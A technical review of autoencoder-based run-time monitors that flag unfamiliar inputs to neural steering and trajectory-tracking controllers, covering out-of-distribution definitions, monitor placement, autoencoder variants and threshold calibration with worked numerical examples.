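# Reconstruction-based run-time monitors for learned vehicle trajectory controllers

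## What does the monitor watch, and when is an input out of distribution?

A learned trajectory controller is a neural network that sets a vehicle's steering, acceleration or braking to keep it on a path. Engineers train the network on recorded or simulated driving, and its behaviour is hard to predict when inputs differ from that training data. One safeguard is a run-time monitor, a separate component that runs alongside the controller and raises an alarm when the controller's inputs or behaviour look abnormal. A reconstruction-based monitor uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each input and then reconstructs it. The monitor treats a poor reconstruction as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Researchers have tested these monitors mostly on networks that steer from camera images. There seem to be no published tests on networks that track a given trajectory from the vehicle's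 measured motion, so the camera results are at best indirect evidence for those controllers.

### The control loop and three kinds of controller

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the conventional self-driving system as a chain. Sensors such as cameras, laser scanners, wheel encoders and inertial units supply measurements. Software locates the vehicle on a map, finds objects and drivable road, and forecasts where other road users will be over the next several seconds. A planner then produces a trajectory, and a control layer turns it into steering, throttle and brake commands. The actuators move the vehicle, which changes the next measurements.

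The control loop matters for monitoring because a controller's actions partly determine its later inputs. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that once a learned driving policy strays from the expert driving it copied, it may enter states that are rare in its training data, where its errors compound.

**Camera-steering networks** replace the whole chain. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained a network at NVIDIA to map the raw pixels of one front-facing camera to a steering command, with a human driver's steering angle as the only training signal. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* (2017) describes the network as one layer that normalises the image, five convolutional layers meant to extract features and three fully connected layers meant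 to act as the steering controller. There is no hard boundary between feature extraction and control, so a monitor has no clean point inside the network at which to read what the road looks like. Guan and colleagues call direct sensor-to-control regression the narrowest form of end-to-end driving. Much later work outputs waypoints or trajectories, which another component must then follow.

**State-tracking networks** follow a reference path. Their inputs are a few numbers: speed, yaw rate (how fast the vehicle turns about its vertical axis) and two tracking errors. *Technical Report of Auriga's 1:10 Scale Autonomous Vehicle Robot* (2026) defines lateral error as the sideways distance from the vehicle's centre to the reference line, and heading error as the angle between the vehicle's orientation and the direction of that line. In *Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control Using Deep Reinforcement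 Learning with MPC-PID Demonstration*, Wu, Kirchner and colleagues (2025) trained a steering network in the driving simulator CARLA. Every 0.05 seconds it receives the waypoints of the desired path and the vehicle's physical state, and returns a steering angle or a rate of change of steering. They gave it the true waypoints instead of the output of perception and planning, so it was never exposed to errors from those stages. The learned agent in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) takes similar inputs, plus the curvature of the path and a predicted lateral error some distance ahead.

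**Correcting networks** adjust the command of a conventional controller. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroDOB*, start from a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which computes steering as a fixed weighted sum of the lateral error, the heading error and their rates of change. Their network reads those four numbers and the LQR command, and outputs a correction:

final steering = LQR steering + learned correction

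Kim and colleagues prove that if the correction stays within a bound, the tracking errors stay within a bound too. The proof assumes the nominal vehicle model, whose coefficients include tyre stiffness, so it does not apply when the tyres behave differently. Switching off the correction leaves a working controller that the monitor can fall back on. In *Trajectory Planning and Control near the Limits* (2026), adding a neural steering module to a standard geometric controller cut the mean tracking error of a small race car by 21.2%. Similar networks are used in road cars. The changelog of sunnypilot, a driver-assistance program, lists a feature called Neural Network Lateral Control, which batpilot's *NNLC (Neural Network Lateral Control)* describes as a network, trained on each vehicle's own torque data, that enhances the standard steering controller.

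### Out-of-distribution inputs

As a working definition, an input is out of distribution (OOD) if the process that produced the training data would rarely or never have produced it. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) observe in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that the field has no agreed definition. They start from two probability distributions, P_train for the training data and P_test for the data in use, and say that a distributional shift has occurred when the two differ. A shift is a property of whole distributions, but a monitor has to classify each input individually. In effect, it tests whether the probability density p_train(x) of an input x is too low, although p_train is unknown and there is no natural cut-off for "too low".

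Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, show that there is no sharp boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. They brightened the test images of an object classifier in steps, and its accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. Nothing in the data determines at which step the images became OOD.

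Whether an input is OOD also depends on what it is compared with. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) distinguish the training data from the operating domain, the conditions the system is designed for. For a traffic-sign reader built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the operating domain. A rare European sign is inside it but may still be OOD for the network if only a few training images contain that sign.

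Most driving examples fall under one of three types, in which x is the input and y the right output for it.

In covariate shift, the input distribution p(x) changes while the relation p(y|x) stays the same. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) uses a simulated emergency braking system in which a network estimates the distance to an obstacle from camera images. Rain alters the images and can cause large errors in the estimate, even though the actual distance is unchanged. The equivalent for a state-tracking network would be a speed or curvature beyond the training range.

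An input can be out of distribution because it contains a new kind of object. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a network that has no category for dogs and so cannot answer correctly. The problem is subtler for a network that estimates a quantity. Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Variational Autoencoder for Classification and Regression for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, note that a distance estimator may fail on a vehicle of a type or size absent from its training data. A state-tracking network does not take objects as input, so a new kind of object can affect it only through a bad path.

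When the vehicle's response changes, the inputs may look ordinary even though the right output for them has changed. Hodge and colleagues give tyre friction as an example, and Sinha and colleagues give slowly degrading actuators. Friction is awkward for a monitor because its effect may not show in the inputs until the car slides. A car can hold the road on a flat curve of radius R up to a speed of about √(μgR), where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration. *VehDyn* (2026) uses μ = 0.85 for dry asphalt and 0.50 for wet stone, which gives limits of about 73 and 56 km/h when R = 50 metres. A car that enters this curve at 65 km/h, well centred and well aligned, gives its controller the same speed, lateral error and heading error on both surfaces. It gets round on asphalt but slides on wet stone, and the readings become unusual only after the slide begins.

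Simulations support this for both conventional and learned controllers. In *VLM-CASE* (2026), conventional controllers that kept a mean lateral error of 2 to 3 centimetres on dry and wet roads slid out of curves on snow at 50 km/h and above. *SceneFactory* (2026) compares two learned driving policies, one trained with information about wet surfaces and one trained only on dry asphalt. They reached their goals about equally often on dry and moderately wet roads, so counting completed trips would have missed the difference in crash risk. On the wet road, a measure of that risk, based on the braking needed to avoid a collision, fell from 37.1 to 27.8 for the first policy and rose from 50.2 to 58.7 for the second.

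A learned controller can perform much worse away from its training conditions. One controller for stunt manoeuvres had a reported success rate of 90.11%, but *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) found a rate of 18.7% in simulation under other starting states, weather and threshold settings. The rate was 16.9% when success also required that the vehicle could recover afterwards.

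### Unusual input, wrong output, hazard

Discussions of monitoring often confuse unusual input data, wrong controller outputs, and hazardous states of the vehicle on its road. Each can occur without the others, as the cases below illustrate.

| Input | Controller's output | Vehicle | Driving case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | Correct | Safe | Low sun washes out the camera image, and the network still steers along the lane |
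| Unusual | Wrong | Hazardous | Rain distorts the image, the estimated distance comes out too long, and the car brakes late |
| Familiar | Wrong | Hazardous | In clear daylight, on a bend like hundreds in the training data, the network steers too little and the car leaves its lane |
| Unusual or familiar | Wrong | Safe | At walking pace on a wide empty road, the network steers slightly too far and recovers at the next step |
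| Familiar | Correct for the given path | Hazardous | A state-tracking network follows its trajectory exactly, and the trajectory runs into a lorry that perception missed |

A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs has trouble with the third row because the inputs there are familiar. Sinha and colleagues note that even without distribution shift (P_test = P_train), a network can do badly on rare inputs that its finite training set hardly covered. Hodge and colleagues add that the training process can also leave gaps when the network fails to learn from adequate data.

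Guérin and colleagues conclude that a monitor should detect wrong outputs. They define a network's scope as the set of inputs it answers correctly, and call all other inputs "out of model scope". For a classifier, whose answers are right or wrong, this criterion is clearer than OOD. Steering has no single right answer, so someone still has to choose a cut-off for how large a deviation counts as an error.

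Detecting every wrong output may still be the wrong goal, because some wrong outputs don't endanger the vehicle. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) presents a monitor for networks that forecast other road users' movements. It detects only "harmful" failures, those that matter to the vehicle's own plan. Ferreira and colleagues cite work in which an obstacle detector's errors were dangerous only at certain speeds and distances. Passengers care about misbehaviours, which are failures of the whole vehicle, such as a collision or a departure from the road, but these are also the furthest from anything an autoencoder measures.

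### Where a monitor can attach

A monitor on the **inputs** needs no access to the controller, and a separate team can build it. Ferreira and colleagues think simple signal statistics are good at catching sensor defects, bad lighting and bad weather but poor at catching new objects, and that autoencoders are more likely to catch subtler changes. However, two networks trained on the same data may learn different features, so an autoencoder may flag an image that the controller handles well, or miss one that it handles badly.

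What a monitor can detect also depends on which input it checks. In the emergency braking system, the camera network passes its distance estimate, together with the car's speed, to a learned braking controller. If rain causes the network to estimate 35 metres when the true distance is 20, the controller still receives an ordinary value. A monitor on the images might detect the rain, but one on the controller's inputs almost certainly would not.

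A monitor on the **internal activations** reads the values in the controller's hidden layers, which reflect how that network processes the input. Ferreira and colleagues find that the best layer to monitor varies between datasets and that there are no settled guidelines for choosing it. They also find that reading many layers can take too much computing time for a vehicle.

Monitoring the **outputs** takes little computation, but most methods for doing so use a classifier's confidence scores, and a typical steering network outputs a single number without a confidence score. The monitor can then only check that number against outputs at nearby times or against physical limits. Such a check can catch a sudden swerve but would miss a wrong command that is smooth and plausible.

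A monitor can also read **inputs and outputs together**. Cai and colleagues tie the compressed form of each input to a prediction network's output for that input, so an ordinary input paired with a mismatched output can raise the score. This seems the most promising option for detecting a changed vehicle response, provided that the monitor reads several moments in a row, covering both the steering command and how far the vehicle then turned. Hodge and colleagues suggest a similar approach for learned policies, using a wrapper that compares observed with learned behaviour. On the 50-metre curve, such a monitor still could not detect the change until the vehicle began to slide.

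### Counting the errors

As a made-up example, suppose a monitor reads 10,000 camera frames, of which 100 are OOD. The other 9,900 come from nominal conditions, meaning those represented in the training data.

| | OOD frames | Nominal frames | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| No alarm | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| All | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is the share of OOD frames that raise an alarm, 80 of 100, or 80%. The other 20 are missed detections. The false alarm rate is the share of nominal frames that raise an alarm, 495 of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, 80 of 575, or about 14%. It is this low despite the 5% false alarm rate because nominal frames are so much more common than OOD frames. The false alarm rate is counted per frame, so at ten frames a second, 5% means 1,800 frames with a false alarm in every hour of ordinary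 driving.

All three figures depend on the threshold, the score above which the monitor raises an alarm. With a lower threshold, the same monitor might catch 95 of the OOD frames and flag 1,980 of the nominal ones. Detection would rise to 95% and false alarms to 20%, while precision would fall below 5%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen OOD frame scores higher than a randomly chosen nominal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Neither the curve nor the area depends on how rare OOD frames are, so they help compare monitors but can't predict precision on the road.

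The area under the curve also depends on which OOD inputs the tester chose. *Monitizer* (2024) used this area to rank monitors on a network that reads handwritten digits, testing noise, higher contrast, inverted colours and rotation separately. It found that tuning a monitor for one kind of OOD input affects its performance on others. Hodge and colleagues want safety requirements to state a false alarm rate at a given detection rate, which is a single point on the curve. For a vehicle, the requirement would also have to name the condition to be detected. The 80% in the table is a rate for unusual frames, and scoring the same alarms against wrong steering commands or misbehaviours could give a very different figure.

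## How does reconstructing an input reveal that it is unfamiliar?

An autoencoder consists of an encoder f and a decoder g. The encoder turns an input x, a list of D numbers, into a latent code z = f(x), usually a much shorter list of d numbers. The decoder turns the code back into D numbers, the reconstruction g(z). For a camera image, D is the number of pixels times the number of colour channels. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) trained steering networks on 66 × 200 colour images, which have 39,600 values each. A state-tracking controller may have fewer than ten inputs.

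Engineers train both halves together on nominal data. For each training input they compute the mean squared error

e(x) = ||x − g(f(x))||² / D

where ||·||² is the sum of the squared differences, and they adjust the weights to make the average of e(x) over the training set as small as possible. After training, the weights stay fixed. On the road, the monitor computes the same e(x) for every new input and uses it as its score, the reconstruction error.

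The method relies on nominal inputs having a lot in common. Most road images show lane edges and a horizon in similar places, and the laws of motion relate a car's speed, rotation and acceleration, so a code of a few numbers is enough to describe a nominal input. An unfamiliar input may vary in ways the code cannot represent. The decoder then returns something closer to the training data, and the difference from the input raises e(x).

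Training reduces the reconstruction error on nominal data but does not penalize a low error on unfamiliar inputs, so it does not guarantee that unfamiliar inputs will have a high error. Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, describe this as a mismatch between the training objective and the detection task. The network's design has to make it reconstruct unfamiliar inputs poorly.

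### The bottleneck

If an autoencoder learned to copy every possible input exactly, so that g(f(x)) = x for all x, its training error would be zero. But unfamiliar inputs would also score zero, so no threshold could separate them from familiar ones. The usual safeguard is a bottleneck, a code with fewer numbers than the input (d < D).

Cai, Chen and Cheng prove that an autoencoder with a small enough code cannot copy every input perfectly. In their network, one linear layer compresses D₀ internal values to d, and another expands them again. Perfect copying requires the product of the two weight matrices to equal the D₀ × D₀ identity matrix. They conclude, by counting equations and unknowns, that this is impossible when d is below D₀/2. Linear algebra gives a stronger result, because the product has rank at most d and so cannot equal the identity whenever d is below D₀. Both arguments rule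 out only perfect copying of every input, and an autoencoder with a bottleneck can still rebuild many inputs that it has never seen.

An autoencoder can also detect anomalies without a bottleneck. In *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?*, Yong and Brintrup (2022) removed the bottleneck by making the code at least as large as the input or by adding connections that bypass the code. Most of these networks did not learn to copy their inputs. With photographs of objects as nominal data and house numbers as anomalies, the best area under the ROC curve was 0.696 with a bottleneck and 0.849 without. On sensor readings from a hydraulic test rig, it was 0.938 with a bottleneck and 0.963 without. Yong and Brintrup suggest that non-linear layers and the training procedure hinder copying.

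None of this was driving data. A purely linear autoencoder without a bottleneck can copy its input. Designers who want a large code can also add a safeguard against this. *DASVDD* (2021) mentions a sparsity constraint, which keeps most of the code's values at or near zero.

### A skid and a sharp turn

A two-signal example shows what the score responds to. A car drives at a constant 20 m/s, and the monitor reads its yaw rate r, in radians per second, and its lateral acceleration a, in metres per second squared. In steady cornering, lateral acceleration equals speed times yaw rate, so a = 20r. To put both signals on a similar scale, divide them by typical values:

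y1 = r / 0.1 and y2 = a / 2

Every steady turn now lies on the line y1 = y2. Suppose the training data contain left and right turns between −3 and 3 on this scale. The simplest suitable autoencoder stores one number, z = (y1 + y2)/2, and rebuilds the input as (z, z), the nearest point on the line.

| Case | Yaw rate (rad/s) | Lateral acceleration (m/s²) | Scaled input | Reconstruction | Mean squared error |
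|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary turn | 0.1 | 2 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Skid | 0.3 | 2 | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | 1 |
| Very sharp turn | 0.5 | 10 | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | 0 |

In the skid, the lateral acceleration implies that the car's path bends at 2/20 = 0.1 rad/s, but the body rotates at 0.3 rad/s, so the tail is swinging out. Each reading lies within the training range, so a separate limit on each signal would miss the abnormal combination. The autoencoder's reconstruction error for this combination is ((3 − 2)² + (1 − 2)²)/2 = 1.

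The very sharp turn gets the same perfect score as the ordinary one, although it is far outside the training data. The autoencoder has learned the relation between the two signals but not how large they should be. The turn is also dangerous, because it needs 10 m/s² and tyres on flat, dry asphalt (μ = 0.85) can supply only about 8.3 m/s².

Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that a linear autoencoder can perfectly reconstruct points arbitrarily far from its training data. It projects each input onto a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent, so any point already there is reconstructed exactly. They show that the same can happen with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Beyond the edge of the training data, no further units switch on or off, so the network behaves like a linear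 one. In one experiment, a small ReLU autoencoder trained on 100 points in two dimensions reconstructed a region well outside the data almost perfectly, with lower error than in much of the area that the training points occupied.

In the cornering example, a second check on the latent code would catch the sharp turn, because its code is z = 5 and training codes never went beyond 3. A limit on each raw signal would also catch it. Ferreira and colleagues describe monitors that run a separate outlier detector on the latent code. This helps, but Bouman and Heskes found that abnormal inputs can also have codes close to those of normal data, which such a detector could miss.

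### Origins in the 1990s

The usual reference for the idea is Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck (1995), *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification*. Their system, Hippo, used an autoencoder trained on examples of only one class. They expected it to reconstruct new members of that class accurately and everything else badly.

A few years earlier, *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* (Pomerleau, 1992) applied reconstruction to a Carnegie Mellon University network that steered a test vehicle from camera images of 30 × 32 pixels. Pomerleau added a second set of outputs that had to rebuild the image from the same hidden units that produced the steering command. Training took about three minutes, while a person drove a quarter to half a mile of road. Because the network had few hidden units and trained on a narrow range of roads, it learned to encode regular features such as road edges and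 lane markings and had no capacity left for unusual ones.

Pomerleau scored each image by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the image and its reconstruction. Unlike squared error, this score is unaffected by overall differences in brightness and contrast. On a quarter-mile stretch that began as a single lane and became a two-lane street, the score had a correlation of 0.92 with the steering error. He used the score to slow the vehicle and to choose between networks trained for different roads.

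This result is encouraging but comes from one short drive, in which most of the variation was between a familiar and an unfamiliar type of road. Unlike most modern monitors, Pomerleau's used the steering network's own hidden units to reconstruct the image, so it measured how well that network had encoded the scene, which a separate autoencoder cannot do. Pomerleau worried that reconstructing the whole image would make the hidden units encode irrelevant detail and harm the steering, though he did not observe this in his tests.

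### From principal components to sequence models

Principal component analysis is the oldest and simplest variant. It finds the d directions along which the training data vary most and projects each input onto them. A fully trained linear autoencoder finds the same subspace, so its reconstruction error is the squared distance from the input to a flat surface, divided by D. The method is fast and easy to inspect. It fits the cornering example because speed is constant there. When speed v varies, the relation a = v·r describes a curved surface in three dimensions, which no flat surface matches.

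A deep autoencoder has several non-linear layers on each side of the code and can follow such a curve. For images, a convolutional autoencoder applies the same small filters across each one, so it needs fewer weights and preserves the spatial layout.

More complicated networks do not necessarily make better monitors. Stocco and colleagues compared five reconstructors on three networks that steer from camera images in a driving simulator. They measured how well each reconstructor separated ordinary windows of 30 frames, about three seconds, from windows shortly before a crash or a departure from the road. The area under the ROC curve was 0.907 for an autoencoder with a single hidden layer, 0.911 for a deep fully connected one, 0.924 for a variational autoencoder (VAE), 0.864 for a convolutional autoencoder and 0.915 for a sequence model. The convolutional network may have scored lower because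 it reconstructs bad weather too well. The single-layer network came close to the best score with little computation, and the autoencoders took about 3 milliseconds per prediction.

Denoising autoencoders make copying a losing strategy during training. Engineers add noise to each input, or blank out part of it, and train the network to recover the clean original:

training loss = ||x − g(f(x + noise))||² / D

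A network that copied its input would copy the noise too. To remove the noise, the network has to learn what nominal inputs look like and map corrupted ones back towards them. During driving, the monitor gives the network the real input without added noise and computes e(x) as before. Stocco and colleagues left this variant to future work.

In a VAE, the compressed form is a probability distribution. For each input, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every number in the code. The network draws a random sample z = μ + σ·ε, where ε comes from a standard normal distribution, and decodes it. Feng, Ng and Easwaran (2021), in *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications*, give the training objective, which the network maximises:

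E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) || p(z))

The first term is the average log-probability of the input given the sampled code. If the decoder assumes equal, fixed noise on every signal, this term is the negative squared error, up to constants. In the second term, q(z|x) is the distribution that the encoder outputs, and p(z) is a fixed reference distribution, usually a standard normal. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q(z|x) departs from p(z). The standard VAE has β = 1. A larger β forces the codes closer to the reference but makes reconstruction less accurate.

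A VAE offers several possible scores. The monitor can decode one sample and compute the squared error, or average the error over many samples to make the score less random. Yong and Brintrup used 100 samples, but Feng and colleagues warn that drawing more than a dozen may be too slow for the small computers in vehicles. If the decoder also outputs a variance for each signal, the monitor can compute a reconstruction probability, which is how probable the actual input is under the decoder's predictions, averaged over the samples. A mismatch then counts for less on a signal that is normally noisy. The monitor can also use the divergence term alone as a score, which requires no decoding.

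A variational autoencoder (VAE) seems to have only a small and unreliable advantage over a plain autoencoder. In Cai, Chen and Cheng's tests on medical images, the two performed about equally well on three of four datasets, and the VAE did slightly worse on the fourth when they scored whole images. In Yong and Brintrup's test with photographs and house numbers, the VAE with a bottleneck had an area under the ROC curve of 0.398, against 0.686 for the plain autoencoder. The VAE's area was below 0.5, so it usually rebuilt the unfamiliar images better than the familiar ones.

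Sequence models use several consecutive readings. Some rebuild a whole window of readings from one code. Others predict the next reading from the previous k readings and score the difference between prediction and measurement. Stocco and colleagues did this with a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries information from one frame to the next. A predictor does not need a bottleneck because the reading it must produce is not among its inputs. However, when readings change little from one step to the next, a predictor can achieve a small error by repeating the last one, so a slow drift into unfamiliar conditions may score low.

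Monitors can also combine the approaches. Hodge and colleagues cite one that joins a VAE with an LSTM to merge several signals over time and rebuild their expected distribution. In *Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (2025), one model predicts a ship's next states and an autoencoder then tries to rebuild the predictions. Feng and colleagues feed their VAE optical flow, a map of how each part of the image moves between frames. This lets the network learn from video without a recurrent model, which would need more computation.

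### Scaling, window length and latent size

Squared errors in different units are not comparable. Suppose a monitor reads speed as well as yaw rate. An error of 0.5 m/s in speed, which may be ordinary, adds 0.25 to the sum of squares. An error of 0.2 rad/s in yaw rate, the size of the excess rotation in the skid, adds only 0.04. If the engineers divide speed by 5 m/s and yaw rate by 0.1 rad/s, the contributions become 0.01 and 4. This problem is not visible in the two-signal example because a point can leave the line in only one direction, so rescaling changes the size of every score but not their order. With three or more signals, the order can change too.

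Yong and Brintrup give a more general form, in which each squared error is divided by a variance σᵢ² for that signal. Leaving out constants, and with the variances fixed, the score is

e(x) = (1/D) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² / σᵢ²

where x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction of signal i. A natural choice for σᵢ² is the autoencoder's usual squared error on that signal in nominal data. Signals that it normally rebuilds closely then carry more weight. In their own experiments, Yong and Brintrup set every variance to 1 and rescaled the signals to the range from 0 to 1. They took the minimum and maximum from the training data only, so that the test data could not influence the scale.

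With this kind of rescaling, the monitor can also detect the very sharp turn. If the decoder ends in a sigmoid, whose output always stays between 0 and 1, it cannot rebuild a reading outside the training range. With training turns from −3 to 3, an input of 5 becomes about 1.33 after rescaling, so the error is at least 0.11 on each signal. For comparison, the skid's error with the simple projection is about 0.03. The protection disappears if the software clips signals to the training range before the monitor reads them. It is also much weaker for camera images, because even a very strange image has pixel values within the normal range. Bouman and Heskes used a sigmoid output on handwritten digits and still constructed an image unlike any training digit with an error of 0.014, well below the lowest error on the training images, 8.47.

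A bounded latent code should limit extrapolation in a similar way. *Latent-Insensitive autoencoders for Anomaly Detection* (2021) reports better results with code values confined between −1 and 1 than with unbounded ones such as ReLU outputs. That method also trained on examples of abnormal data, so its results may not carry over to a monitor trained only on nominal driving.

A window must be long enough to contain both a steering command and the vehicle's response to it, but averaging over many readings dilutes a short fault. If 5 of 50 readings have an error of 1 and the rest have no error, the window's score is only 0.1. Longer windows also require more inputs. With one reading every 0.05 seconds, two seconds of five signals make 200 numbers.

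No published study seems to compare window lengths for monitors on trajectory controllers. The nearest example is *A Deep Learning Framework for Generation and Analysis of Driving Scenario Trajectories* (Demetriou, Alfsvg and colleagues, 2020), which applied a recurrent autoencoder to recordings of other cars cutting in. The recordings lasted 3 to 7 seconds, or 30 to 70 readings. Padding them to equal length would have filled more than half of the shortest ones with invented values, so the researchers trained the autoencoder on groups of recordings of equal length. A monitor that always reads the same number of recent seconds avoids this problem because its inputs are all the same length.

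A latent code that is too large can encode abnormal details, while one that is too small cannot describe normal variation, so even familiar inputs get high scores. On one set of chest X-rays, Cai, Chen and Cheng measured an area under the ROC curve of 0.605 with 128 numbers in the code, 0.729 with four and 0.665 with one. On brain scans, 32 numbers worked best and four did much worse. They argue that the code should hold as much information as the nominal data contain and no more.

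For vehicle signals, engineers can estimate a starting code size from the physics. Steady cornering at a fixed speed varies only in how sharp the turn is, so one number is enough to describe it. Varying the speed adds a second. Transient manoeuvres, slopes and longer windows will need more. Reconstruction error on nominal data generally keeps falling as the code grows, so engineers cannot choose the size from that error alone. They also need some abnormal examples on which to compare detection across code sizes.

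### Inputs alone or with commands

The monitor can reconstruct the controller's inputs alone or together with its commands. Including the command from the same instant may help less than expected, because a typical learned controller always gives the same command for the same input. If the monitor is trained on drives by that controller, the autoencoder learns the controller's wrong commands on familiar inputs as normal. Training on a human driver's commands avoids this, since the monitor can then flag combinations of input and command that the human would not have produced.

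Commands are more useful in a window that also contains the vehicle's response, because a weak actuator or a slippery road changes the relation between the two. Feng and colleagues cite a detector that pairs related signals this way, such as wheel torque and acceleration. *MAVFI* (2021) uses a single autoencoder on a small drone, with encoder layers of 13, 6 and 3 units, to process values from perception, planning and control together. The autoencoder detected faults better than separate statistical checks on each stage, which supports the idea that relations between signals contain information missing from the individual signals.

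A monitor can also judge reconstruction errors by their effect on the controller's output. Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang (2021), in *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection*, feed both the original input and its reconstruction to the monitored network and score the difference between the two outputs. For a steering network, the score would be the difference between the two steering angles. A badly reconstructed cloud would then cause no alarm unless it changed the steering angle. Rausch and colleagues report fewer missed detections than with pixel error, but only on handwritten digits. On the road, the method would miss an obstacle that had no effect on the steering network's output, because the two angles would match even if the reconstruction left the obstacle out.

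## How is the alarm threshold chosen?

Engineers normally set the threshold, θ, using only scores from nominal driving, which are plentiful. Stocco and colleagues explain that unexpected conditions are by definition unknown at training time, because engineers who knew them would use them to train a better network. Engineers choose an acceptable false alarm rate, ε, and set θ so that a fraction ε of nominal scores exceeds it.

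A threshold chosen to limit false alarms leaves the detection rate unknown. A high enough threshold would meet any limit on false alarms, so *Finite sample guarantees for quantile estimation*, a 2021 paper on detectors in control systems, looks for the smallest threshold that meets a given limit.

A threshold chosen to limit false alarms can be far from the best one for detection. Farid and colleagues, whose monitor checks trajectory forecasts, set thresholds without labelled data by treating the top 5% of predicted costs as anomalous. The version built to limit false alarms stayed within its 5% bound, but the one built to limit misses exceeded its bound. Human labellers had marked more situations as anomalous than the top 5%. The best threshold on the ROC curve, which missed 7% of anomalies, corresponded to roughly the top 35% of predicted costs.

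### The calibration set

An autoencoder tends to reconstruct its training inputs with less error than new nominal inputs, so a threshold set on the training errors will be too low and produce more false alarms than planned. Engineers therefore set the threshold on a calibration set, which is nominal data that the autoencoder has never trained on. Stocco and colleagues instead describe fitting their threshold to errors on the training set.

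The benefit of setting the threshold on normal samples held back from training depends on how far the autoencoder has overfitted. *F1-EV Score* (2023) cites earlier work in which holding back samples this way did not improve the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. That work did not concern vehicles, and a monitor can have a good F1 score without having the false alarm rate the engineers asked for.

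A random split of driving data is not enough, because it would put nearly identical neighbouring frames in both the training and calibration sets. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) kept 10% of their training data for calibration and placed each recording or scene entirely in one set. Their monitors use the internal features of mapping and planning networks, but the same precaution applies to an autoencoder.

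### Empirical quantiles

The simplest rule sorts the n calibration scores and takes one near the top. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, give the version with a guarantee, in which θ is the score at position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

counting from the smallest, with ⌈ ⌉ meaning "round up". With 1,000 scores and ε = 1%, this is the 991st. A new nominal score then exceeds θ with probability at most 1%, whatever the shape of the distribution. The only assumption is exchangeability: the calibration scores and the new score must be equally likely to occur in any order.

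The guarantee is an average over all possible calibration sets. The actual false alarm rate varies from set to set, following a Beta distribution. With 1,000 independent scores and a target of 1%, the rate falls between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of sets. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) gives a similar example, in which a threshold calibrated for a 10% error rate has a 60% chance of keeping the rate at or below 10% and a 90% chance of keeping it at or below 12%.

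A thousand calibration scores are too few to set a threshold for a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. On average, only 0.1 of the scores would lie above the correct threshold, and the formula calls for the 1,001st score, which does not exist. Using the largest score instead gives an average false alarm rate of about 1 in 1,000, ten times the target, and only a 10% chance of meeting the target. The formula needs at least 9,999 scores. With exactly that many, θ is the largest score, and the actual false alarm rate still has a 14% chance of being more than double the target.

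These figures assume that the scores are independent. At ten readings a second, 1,000 consecutive readings cover only 100 seconds, perhaps on a single road in the same light. They contain much less information than 1,000 readings from separate drives, and readings from later driving are unlikely to be exchangeable with them.

### Mean plus k standard deviations

Another common rule sets θ = m + k·s, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the nominal scores and k is often 3. *FourStat* (2026), which compares several threshold rules, traces this one to Shewhart's work of 1930. If the scores are normally distributed, 0.13% of them exceed the threshold when k = 3. If their distribution is unknown, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the share is at most 1/(1 + k²), or 10% for the same k.

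Squared errors cannot be negative and usually have a long upper tail, so a normal distribution describes them poorly. Setting the threshold θ at the mean plus three standard deviations also makes it sensitive to bad data. Suppose 1,000 nominal scores have a mean of 0.038 and a standard deviation of 0.010, which gives θ = 0.068. Replacing one ordinary frame with a corrupted frame that scores 1 raises θ to about 0.135 but hardly changes the 99% quantile.

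### A fitted Gamma distribution

Stocco and colleagues fit a Gamma distribution to the scores, because the raw data contain too few high errors to estimate a small false alarm rate. Their density for a score x is

f(x) = β^α · x^(α−1) · e^(−βx) / Γ(α)

where α is the shape, β is the rate and Γ is the gamma function. For a VAE on images from the simulated driving of one steering network, they estimate α = 15 and β = 392. The mean score is then α/β = 0.038 and the standard deviation is √α/β = 0.0099.

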